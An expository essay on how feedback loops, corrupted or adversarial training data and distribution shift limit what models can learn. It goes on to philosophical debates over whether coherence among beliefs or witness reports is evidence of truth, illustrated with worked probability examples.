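Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give an example in which a hospital wants to treat fewer end-stage cancer patients with a form of radiotherapy that relieves symptoms but has side effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withholds radiotherapy from the patients it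 would help.

In a hypothetical example, half the hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. Doctors now treat only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

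| | Old records | With the model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Survival of all patients | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC of the forecasts | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For every 1,000 patients, 100 more now die within six months. The AUC rises because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC will conclude that the model works better.

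At first, poor calibration is a warning sign, since the model forecasts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. Retraining removes this sign by correcting the forecast to 20%, but doctors continue to withhold a treatment that would double these patients' chances of survival. The retrained model is performatively stable. Its forecasts even have a lower mean squared error (0.20) than accurate forecasts had when everyone received treatment (0.24), because the extra deaths have made survival easier to predict.

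*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that a model can lower its error either by learning the existing pattern or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Either way, a stable model can still give bad results. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for a stable model arrive at the one with the highest possible average loss on the data it brings about. More sensitive tests of the forecasts may not help either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no efficient computation could tell its predictions from the true results.

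### Harmful models that stay accurate

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when such harm goes unnoticed. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They analyze a model that divides patients into two groups, used in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

If the treatment never hurts either group and doctors give it to patients with good forecasts, the model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on past records. Whether it does harm depends on the earlier treatment policy, so a change in AUC can't be interpreted without knowing that policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a rise in AUC means that the patients who lost their treatment are doing worse, whereas if it used to treat no one, the same rise means that the newly treated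 patients are doing better.

Conversely, a hospital may withdraw a model because its AUC fell, even though the model was helping doctors prevent heart attacks. Suppose doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients it rates as high-risk, and the drugs work. Those patients then have heart attacks at a rate closer to everyone else's, which lowers the AUC.

The researchers also proved that a model that is calibrated both on past records and after doctors start using it can't have improved any treatment decisions. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or the changes affect only patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. The retrained model in the example is consistent with this result, even though it is calibrated and people are dying under the new policy. The records it learned from already reflected that policy, so introducing the model didn't change how doctors treated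 anyone.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the theorems cover a deliberately simple setting. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated more varied treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. That expectation may be correct, but once doctors stop treating these patients, the patients' deaths are no longer evidence for it.

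*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the problem could persist as medicine improves. A hospital might refuse ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This requires recording which outcomes were influenced, and it leaves less data to learn from.

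### Kind and wicked learning environments

Feedback loops can mislead people too. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was admired for recognising typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between them, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

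Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and complete, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment because they find out the next day whether it rained, and their forecasts don't affect the rain. In a wicked environment, experience can increase a person's confidence without improving their judgement. The physician could have discovered his mistake by comparing his patients with similar people he had never touched, but his own record of successes gave him no reason to look.

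Feedback can also be missing for only one kind of decision, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it lends to applicants whose forecast chance of repayment is at least 90%, and its model forecasts 70% for self-employed applicants when the true figure is 95%. The bank rejects them all, so it never sees the repayments that would show its forecast was too low. If the model had instead forecast 95% for a group whose true figure was 70%, the bank would have granted the loans and discovered the error when about 30 in every 100 borrowers defaulted.

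The bank has no outcomes for the people it rejects, whereas the hospitals in the asthma case recorded an outcome for every patient, though under unusually intensive care. The bank could estimate how many rejected applicants would repay by lending to a random 100 of them. If 95 repaid, it could be fairly confident that the true repayment rate was well above 70%. But if the model was right, about 30 of them would default. In a hospital, a similar experiment that randomly gave or withheld treatment would put patients at risk.

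Language models can create a similar loop when their output ends up on the web and later models train on it. Suppose 60% of the human-written passages on some question give the same false answer, and a model always writes the most common answer. If the next training set is half human text and half model text, the false answer's share rises to 80%, and if it is all model text, the share rises to 100%. Correct answers become rarer even though nobody has found new evidence against them. If half of every new training set is human text, the share stays at 80%, so the human text limits the damage but doesn't undo it.

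## What can be learned when part of the data is corrupted

A better training method might eliminate some of the errors described so far, but others are unavoidable for any learner. Mathematicians have worked out how much corruption it takes to cause these unavoidable errors.

### Robust estimation

Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings of a quantity whose true value is 10. Ninety readings are close to 10, and an attacker has set the other ten to 1,000. The mean is about 109, but the median (the middle value when the readings are in order) is still about 10. Robust estimation is the study of methods, such as the median, that stay close to the truth when a limited share of the data has been changed arbitrarily.

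Even a robust method such as the median loses some accuracy. If ten of 100 readings are falsely recorded as 1,000 and the honest ones are spread evenly between 9 and 11, the median moves from 10 to about 10.1. With 40 false readings, it moves to about 10.7. Taking more readings doesn't remove this error if the corrupted share stays the same. With 60 false readings, the median is 1,000. No other method can fix this from the readings alone, because a true value of 1,000 with 40 faulty readings near 10 would produce the same data.

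### Random and malicious errors

When a learner sorts cases into two classes, random errors in the labels are surprisingly easy to overcome. Suppose each label is flipped with probability η. A rule whose true error rate is *R* then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)*R*.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses this formula to explain why random noise doesn't change the ranking of rules. If 20% of labels are flipped, a spam filter with a true error rate of 5% has a measured rate of 23%, and one with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 26%. The better filter still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from five points to three and takes more data to detect. The sample size that guarantees a good choice grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. At 50% noise, the labels contain no information about the true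 classes.

Under malicious noise, an adversary gets to replace each example with probability η. The adversary can choose both the input and the label, and knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* only if

η < *e*/(1 + *e*).

For an error rate of 5%, the corrupted share must stay below about 4.8%. More data or computing power cannot raise this limit.

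The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two possible spam rules agree on 95% of mail and disagree only about one newsletter, which makes up the other 5%. An attacker who controls 4.76% of the examples uses them all to submit the newsletter with the wrong label. Honest copies of the newsletter, with the right label, make up 95.24% × 5% = 4.76% of all examples. The learner therefore sees the newsletter marked "spam" and "not spam" equally often, whichever rule is true. If the filter always gives the newsletter the same label, its error rate is at least 5% under one of the two rules.

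An attacker who controls 10% of the examples can force an error rate of about 11%. A learner can get close to that rate by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

Learners that see examples of only one class tolerate much less corruption. Kearns and Li studied rules that require several yes-or-no features to have particular values. To learn such a rule with an error rate of at most *e* from positive examples alone, the corrupted share of the data must be below *e*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of features. For 21 features and a 5% error rate, the limit is 0.25%.

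The main limit is looser for learners that can answer with probabilities. In the newsletter example, a filter that randomly marks the newsletter as spam half the time is wrong on 2.5% of mail under either rule. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no such learner can guarantee an error rate below ½ × η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that gets arbitrarily close to this limit with a reasonable amount of data. The method can therefore achieve a 5% error rate with up to about 9.1% corruption. A filter that gives definite answers can do about as well if the disputed messages are all different, because it can call half of them spam. The stricter limit therefore applies when a single input keeps recurring.

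Blanc also considers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace. If this attacker replaces 5% of the data, the best guaranteed error rate is about 10% for definite answers and 7.5% for randomised ones. The rate falls to 5% if the learner also has a large enough set of trustworthy inputs, even without labels. These help because they show how common each kind of input really is.

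These limits apply only to the average error, and an attacker can concentrate the errors where they do the most harm, as with a backdoor. In the newsletter example, all the errors involve one sender.

### When most of the data are false

If half or more of the data may be false, a learner usually can't guarantee a single good answer, but it may be able to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed methods for this task, called list-decodable learning. The methods assume that a known share α of the data is honest and nothing about the rest.

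Suppose 30 of 100 readings are near 10, 30 are near 500 and 40 are near 1,000. If at least 30 readings are correct and the correct readings lie close together, the true value must be near one of these three numbers. An attacker can't create many candidates, because each one needs about 30 readings. The learner can discard false readings that lie far from any large group. False readings within the correct group can shift its average only a little.

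Charikar and colleagues extended this idea to data with many dimensions, where groups are harder to find. For averages, the guaranteed limit on the error of the best answer on the list grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the honest share of the data. If that share falls from 25% to 1%, the limit grows about fivefold.

The learner can't tell from the same data which answer on the list is right. Charikar and colleagues therefore also studied the semi-verified model, in which the learner uses a large untrusted dataset to narrow the possibilities to a list, then chooses from it using a few data points that someone has carefully checked. The number of checked points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a roughly constant number of checks.

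Using verified data points to choose from a list of candidate answers can't make the chosen answer more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so learners that chose among them this way also had large errors.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

The same difficulty arises with text. Suppose 50 websites report that a factory leaked chemicals into a river in May, and their photographs, laboratory results and witness statements are all consistent. Another 50 report that the factory had closed in April, with equally consistent redundancy notices and interviews. Consider two possibilities, one in which the first group is honest and someone invented the second group's reports, and one in which the reverse is true. Suppose the forgers are skilful enough that these 100 reports are equally probable in both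 cases.

By Bayes's rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(reports | first world) / P(reports | second world).

The last fraction is 1, so reading the reports doesn't change the odds. A learner that had no reason to favour either world beforehand should still give each a probability of 50%. No procedure can do better than 50% in both worlds, because a learner that sides with the first bloc with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second. The learner can't identify the honest bloc by how well its reports support one another, because the invented reports support one another equally well.

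If one bloc is larger, its size is evidence only if we also assume something else, such as that forgers are usually outnumbered or that the sites write independently. If the blocs are not perfectly matched, a detail in the photographs that is three times as likely in the first world as in the second moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the first.

Evidence from outside the two blocs can settle the question quickly. Suppose an inspector who visits the site is right 90% of the time in either world. Three inspectors who make independent errors give a correct majority verdict with probability

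0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

If three inspectors are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, three matching verdicts turn even odds into odds of 729 to 1 in favour of that verdict. A two-to-one split gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the majority verdict, the same as a single inspection. If all three inspectors rely on the same photograph and so make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 90% of the time.

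Inspecting the factory settles every dispute between the blocs only if the bloc that is right about the factory is also right about everything else. A careful forger might lie only where checking is hard. Checking randomly chosen disputed claims makes this strategy less effective, but some claims may be impossible to check.

### What can be guaranteed under distribution shift

A learner can face the same problem even if all its training data are correct, because the cases in deployment may follow a different rule. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a rule's error after such a shift. With high probability, for every rule the learner might choose,

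deployment error ≤ training-distribution error + ½*d* + λ + sampling margin.

| Term | What it measures | What is needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-distribution error | How often the rule is wrong on cases like those in training | Labelled training cases |
| ½*d* | The largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two candidate rules disagree | Unlabelled inputs from both distributions |
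| Sampling margin | Allowance for estimating *d* from a finite sample | The number of unlabelled inputs and the complexity of the candidate rules |
| λ | The lowest total error that any single candidate rule can have on the two distributions together | Labels from both distributions |

The term λ is large when no single rule works well in both training and deployment. It can't be estimated without deployment labels, because part of it is an error rate in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of these labels to measure λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a rule from elsewhere.

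The X-ray example from the section on shortcuts shows how much can depend on λ. The candidates are all the rules that use the shadow and the lettering, and the learner has chosen the one that follows the lettering, which has a training error of 5%. The two features agree for 77% of patients in training and 50% at the new hospital, so ½*d* is 27 percentage points. With plenty of data, the sampling margin is negligible.

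If the lettering no longer predicts illness, the best single rule is to follow the shadow. That rule is wrong 20% of the time in each place, so λ is 40%. The upper limit on the error is then 72%, and the actual error is 50%. If only the mix of patients has changed, the best rule is still to follow the lettering. λ is then about 14%, the upper limit is about 46%, and the actual error is 9%. The training data and the unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases.

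As the example suggests, the limit is often too loose to predict the actual error. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained programs to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then applied them to another type. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone exceeded 50%, the error rate of random guessing, but larger estimated distances did go with larger errors. The researchers left out λ because they expected a single rule, based on positive and negative words, to work for all products. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it came from their knowledge of language rather than from unlabelled data.

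Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee success without deployment labels unless both *d* and λ are small. This remains true under covariate shift, where any given input has the same label in training and deployment. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a line. The training points are the odd-numbered ones, all labelled 0, and the deployment points are the even-numbered ones, all labelled 1. No point appears in both sets, so no input changes its label. A learner that can only divide the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two sets, and the rule that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on essentially every deployment point.

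The proof again compares two worlds, one where the even-numbered points are all labelled 1 and one where they are all labelled 0. The learner's data is the same in both, so the learner's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

The same paper warns against automatically reweighting training examples to match the inputs seen in deployment. It describes two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled deployment inputs. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

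### No free lunch, and "grue"

All these guarantees require an assumption that the data cannot establish, such as that most readings are uncorrupted or that λ is small. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that some such assumption is always necessary. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and nasty bowls. Any method of prediction gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three, and no days right in one. Averaged over the eight sequences, every method is right half the time.

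This applies equally to a method that expects the past to continue and one that expects the opposite. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes more generally that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf conclude that learning is possible only if one rules out some possible worlds in advance.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in the 1950s. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

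Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. We need a date to define "grue", but a speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need one to define "green". The date is therefore not a good reason to reject "grue". Goodman argued that people should prefer the terms they have long used in successful predictions. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some reason to expect a pattern to continue, and Goodman's puzzle shows that "the pattern continues" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the categories.

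Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method can learn from data without some built-in bias, but they reject the conclusion that all methods are equally good. They first object to the averaging, which treats every possible sequence as equally likely. Under that assumption, bowls of oatmeal are like tosses of a fair coin, and earlier bowls carry no information about later ones. This amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and the theorems give no reason to assume that.

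Their second objection is that many standard methods take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that someone chose for the problem. We can then ask whether a method does as well as possible given its model. Suppose the model allows only that the oatmeal is always tasty or never tasty. Predicting the same as yesterday then leads to at most one mistake in three days, while predicting the opposite of yesterday leads to at least two. If the model is right, the first method is better, regardless of how the two methods perform on average in other worlds.

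This reply justifies choosing the rule with the fewest training errors over the one with the most, but choosing a model still requires knowledge of the particular subject. The median is a good method when there is reason to think that most of the readings are uncorrupted, but that reason has to come from outside the readings.

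## Does coherence make a set of beliefs more likely to be true?

In the factory example, the invented reports supported one another just as well as the honest ones did, so mutual support could not show which group was honest. Yet detectives, historians and scientists regularly treat mutual support as a sign of truth. Some philosophers go further and defend coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by how well it and the person's other beliefs support one another.

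### The case for coherentism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* presents coherentism as a response to a regress. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. Her reason is another belief, which also needs a reason, and so on without end. Foundationalists stop the regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, because they are self-evident or because experience supports them directly. But few beliefs are self-evident, and the philosopher Donald Davidson complained that nobody had explained how an experience could justify a belief. If someone doubts a thermometer reading and looks again, the second look gives her another belief to compare with the first.

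In a 1985 book, Laurence BonJour answered that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief acquires it by being part of that system rather than from the previous belief in a line. For BonJour, a coherent system has no contradictions, many strong inferential links between its beliefs, and few unexplained anomalies. It also doesn't split into unconnected parts.

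In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave a reason to connect coherence with truth. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so false witnesses would hardly ever agree by accident. Their statements don't have to be identical, as long as they support one another. For example, one witness might say that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and a third that he deposited a large sum the next day. Lewis hoped to justify trust in memory this way, and BonJour extended the idea to beliefs that arise without inference, such as perceptual beliefs.

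### Isolated systems and rival systems

The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be coherent without any connection to the world. A good novel is highly coherent, perhaps more so than reality, but that is no reason to believe it. The alternative systems objection is that for every coherent set of beliefs, there could be others that are equally coherent but contradict it. If coherence were enough to justify belief, we would be justified in believing any of them.

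Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour required a system to attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. Someone who believed a novel would soon see things that conflicted with it, and would have to give up either the novel or her trust in her eyes. But a system can treat unreliable perceptions as reliable. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) also suspects that BonJour's theory depends entirely on this requirement and not on coherence.

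### A model with two witnesses

A simple model shows when agreement is evidence. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random, so any particular innocent suspect has a probability of 0.6/9, or 1/15, of being the one named. A report is therefore six times as likely if the suspect it names is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds against each suspect start at 9 to 1. After *k* independent reports that all name the same man,

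odds of guilt = 6^*k* / 9.

One report gives odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4. Two reports give odds of 36 to 9, a probability of 0.8, and three give a probability of 0.96.

Two such witnesses both name the culprit 16% of the time and name the same innocent man 4% of the time, so 80% of their agreements are correct. With 1,000 suspects instead of ten, they would agree on an innocent man only about 0.04% of the time, and 99.8% of their agreements would be correct. This illustrates Lewis's point about the number of stories a false witness could tell.

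The result depends on how reliable the witnesses are and on what connects them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone coached all the witnesses to name this suspect, whether or not he is guilty. Two matching reports then have a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58 if he is guilty and about 0.502 if he is innocent. These probabilities are close, so the reports raise his probability of guilt only from 0.10 to 0.11.

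| Witnesses | One report | Two matching reports | Three matching reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Independent, right 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Independent, right 10% of the time (chance) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right 40% of the time, 50% chance of coaching | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Right 40% of the time, 1% chance of coaching | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

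In the last row, a third matching report lowers the probability of guilt. Uncoached witnesses of this quality rarely all agree, so each additional matching report makes coaching more likely. With ten matching reports, the probability of guilt is back to about 0.10.

### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis held that agreement helps only if each report has some credibility of its own, while BonJour argued that independence was enough. The third row of the table supports Lewis, and Olsson proved the general result. A report with no credibility is equally likely whether its claim is true or false. If such reports are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so the full set of reports is also equally likely in both cases and their agreement is no evidence for the claim.

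BonJour's view is partly right. Reports that nobody should accept individually can deserve acceptance together, but only if each one already raises the probability a little on its own. For example, if witnesses are each right 40% of the time, one report against a suspect leaves him probably innocent, but two make him probably guilty.

Michael Huemer published an early version of this argument against BonJour in 1997 and later decided that it was mistaken. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that the argument assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the suspect is guilty, one witness's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Coherentists need only the weaker condition that, after the first witness has named the suspect, the second is more likely to name him too if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

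Suppose that if a suspect is guilty, two witnesses either both name him or both stay silent, with equal probability. If he is innocent, exactly one of them names him, and each is equally likely to do so. Each witness names him half the time whether or not he is guilty, so one report alone is not evidence either way. Two reports naming him prove his guilt, but so does silence from both witnesses. Huemer shows that some version of this problem always arises under the weaker condition, and he assumes that coherentists would not want it.

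Huemer avoids this conflict with probability theory by redefining a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of guilt unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. But in doing so he concedes most of what Lewis wanted. Before the second witness speaks, there is some chance that he will agree, which would raise the probability of guilt, and some chance that he won't, which would leave it unchanged. The first report alone must therefore raise the probability. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

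Olsson argues that the final probability of a set of matching memories depends on how credible each one is to begin with. Lewis was therefore also too optimistic in thinking that coherence could make memories nearly certain even though we can't say what that starting credibility is. In the table, two matching reports give a probability of 0.8 with the better witnesses but 0.36 with the worse ones, who would need five matching reports to pass 0.8. Someone who knows only that the witnesses are better than chance can't tell how much agreement is enough.

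### More coherent but less probable

Since the degree of coherence alone doesn't fix a probability, philosophers turned to the more modest question of whether coherence is truth-conducive, meaning that a more coherent set of beliefs is always more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it is not. In their example, as recounted in Merricks's *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him 200 miles away. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has added a belief that might be false, so the chance that all her beliefs are true has gone down.

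The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a simpler case, in which one person reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until a third person reports that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that before any reports, the possibilities are as follows:

| What Tweety might be | Probability |
|---|---|
| Penguin | 1% |
| Another flightless bird | 1% |
| Flying bird | 48% |
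| Flightless animal other than a bird | 48% |
| Flying animal other than a bird | 2% |

There is a 2% chance that the first two claims are both true and a 1% chance that all three are, so Klein and Warfield are right about the claims taken by themselves.

However, the detective and Tweety's owner also know that someone reported each claim. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that a longer, more coherent set of claims can be more probable than a shorter one once we take all the reports into account. Suppose the three reports are independent, and each is ten times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false. After the first two reports, the probability that both claims are true is 17%. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 48%. The penguin report raises the probability of the other two claims by more than enough to offset the risk of adding another claim.

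Merricks replies instead that we should ask whether coherence makes particular beliefs more likely to be true, because a person can keep a system free of falsehood by believing almost nothing. Adding the belief that Dunnit has a twin makes his guilt more likely and makes none of the detective's earlier beliefs less likely. In the Tweety case, the third report raises the probability that Tweety is a bird from 59% to 77%.

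Philosophers also disagree about how to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It rises from 0.08 to 4 when the penguin report arrives. A rival measure, which divides the same probability by the probability that at least one claim is true, falls from about 0.02 to 0.01.

### The impossibility results

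Two theorems aim to show that no measure can make coherence truth-conducive, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, describe witnesses as if they were medical tests. Let *x* be the probability of a report if its claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. A witness's reliability is 1 − *x*. For three claims from equally reliable, independent witnesses,

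P(all true, given the reports) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³),

where *a*ᵢ is the prior probability that exactly *i* of the claims are false. They compare two sets of three claims.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: all three true | 5% | 5% |
| Prior: exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Prior: exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| Prior: all three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given reports of reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
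| All true, given reports of reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Reliable witnesses almost never make two false reports, so the main danger is a single error, which is more likely in the first set. Less reliable witnesses often make two false reports, which is the main danger in the second set. The order of the two sets reverses at a reliability of 0.8.

Any measure based only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the two sets the same way however reliable the witnesses are. If it ranks the first set higher, it is wrong when reliability is 0.9, and if it ranks the second higher, it is wrong when reliability is 0.5. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that four principles can't all be true: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, it applies to sets of any size, it can rank any two sets, and more of it means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. The principles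 are compatible for sets of two claims, provided that "other things" include the prior probability that both claims are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Olsson that needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness either always tells the truth or always picks an answer at random, and nobody knows which. Suppose both name the same man from a group of equally likely suspects.

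| Suspects | Chance that each witness is a truth-teller | Probability that the named man is guilty | Updated chance that each witness is a truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% | 85% |

When witnesses name the same suspect, Shogenji's measure rates their agreement as more coherent if there were ten suspects than if there were two. But if most witnesses are unreliable, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true. A measure that ranked the two cases the other way would be wrong when half of the witnesses are truth-tellers. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between such cases can rate the reports that are less likely to be true as more coherent.

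The theorems hold different things fixed. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets with the same reliability and the same prior probability that all the claims are true. Olsson fixes only the probability that a witness is reliable before any reports come in, and lets it change as they do. His cases are not a fair comparison by Bovens and Hartmann's standard, because the named man starts with a probability of 50% in one and 10% in the other. Olsson replies that prior probability and coherence can't be separated, because fixing one restricts the values the other can take.

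### Replies to the theorems

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann give up the principle that any two sets of beliefs can be ranked by coherence. They count one set as at least as coherent as another only if it scores at least as high on their measure at every level of reliability.

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest that a coherentist could instead call two sets equally coherent whenever reliability determines which is more probable. The claim that more coherent sets are more probable would then not apply to those two sets. They answer Olsson similarly, accepting that coherence does not distinguish between cases where two witnesses say exactly the same thing.

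This reply saves the claim by making it apply less often. Moving one percentage point of prior probability from "all three false" to "exactly one false" in the first of the two sets above makes that set less probable at every level of reliability, but whether it is more probable than the second set still depends on reliability. Both versions would then be exactly as coherent as the second set, and so as coherent as each other, even though the original is always more likely to be true.

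Meijs and Douven's other main reply is that we should compare sets whose individual claims have equal prior probabilities. They contrast three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) with three related ones (this bird is black, it is a crow, it has a lifelong mate). If both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, the unrelated claims must be individually more probable because they don't support one another. At some levels of reliability, this advantage makes the unrelated set more likely to be true. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample when the individual claims have equal priors, but they had no proof that none exists.

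Huemer likewise proposes holding the individual probabilities fixed, in addition to reliability and the prior probability that all the claims are true. With three claims, which of two sets is more likely to be entirely true then no longer depends on reliability, but with four claims it still can. Suppose the prior probabilities that zero, one, two, three and four claims are false are 5%, 5%, 55%, 0% and 35% in one set, and 5%, 14%, 7%, 69% and 5% in another. Every individual claim in both sets can have a prior probability of 36.25%. But the first set is more likely to be entirely true when reliability is 0.9 (83% against 76%), and the second is slightly more likely when it is 0.5 (22.0% against 21.3%).

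Adding further conditions might remove such cases. *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions* defends an earlier proof that coherence can be truth-conducive under suitable conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that holding more and more things fixed may make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

Gregory Wheeler objects to the independence conditions. Both theorems assume that each report depends only on the fact it describes, but real reports and beliefs are often connected in other ways. He therefore regards the witness models as a special case, not a neutral test of coherence. His objection limits the theorems' scope, but it doesn't make coherence alone a better guide to truth. When reports can influence one another or share a cause, their value as evidence depends on those connections as well as on their content.

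### What coherence can still do

The original calculation still holds despite these results. If each report has some credibility and the reports are independent, a second report of the same claim makes it more probable. The theorems rule out the claim that more coherence always means a higher chance of truth, but coherence works better as a rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures.

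Coherence can also be evidence that witnesses are reliable. In the table for Olsson's theorem, agreement on one of ten suspects always raises the chance that a witness is a truth-teller by more than agreement on one of two, even when the named man is less likely to be guilty than in the two-suspect case. Olsson and Stefan Schubert proved a result of this kind for Shogenji's measure in restricted cases, but Schubert later showed that no measure has this property in general. Incoherence is also useful evidence, because if two witnesses name different men, at least one is wrong.

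A misleading environment can remove either of the conditions that make agreement valuable. For example, a culprit's disguise may be so good that witnesses name him only 5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The witnesses then lack individual credibility, and two independent reports that name the same man lower the probability that he is guilty from 0.10 to about 0.02.

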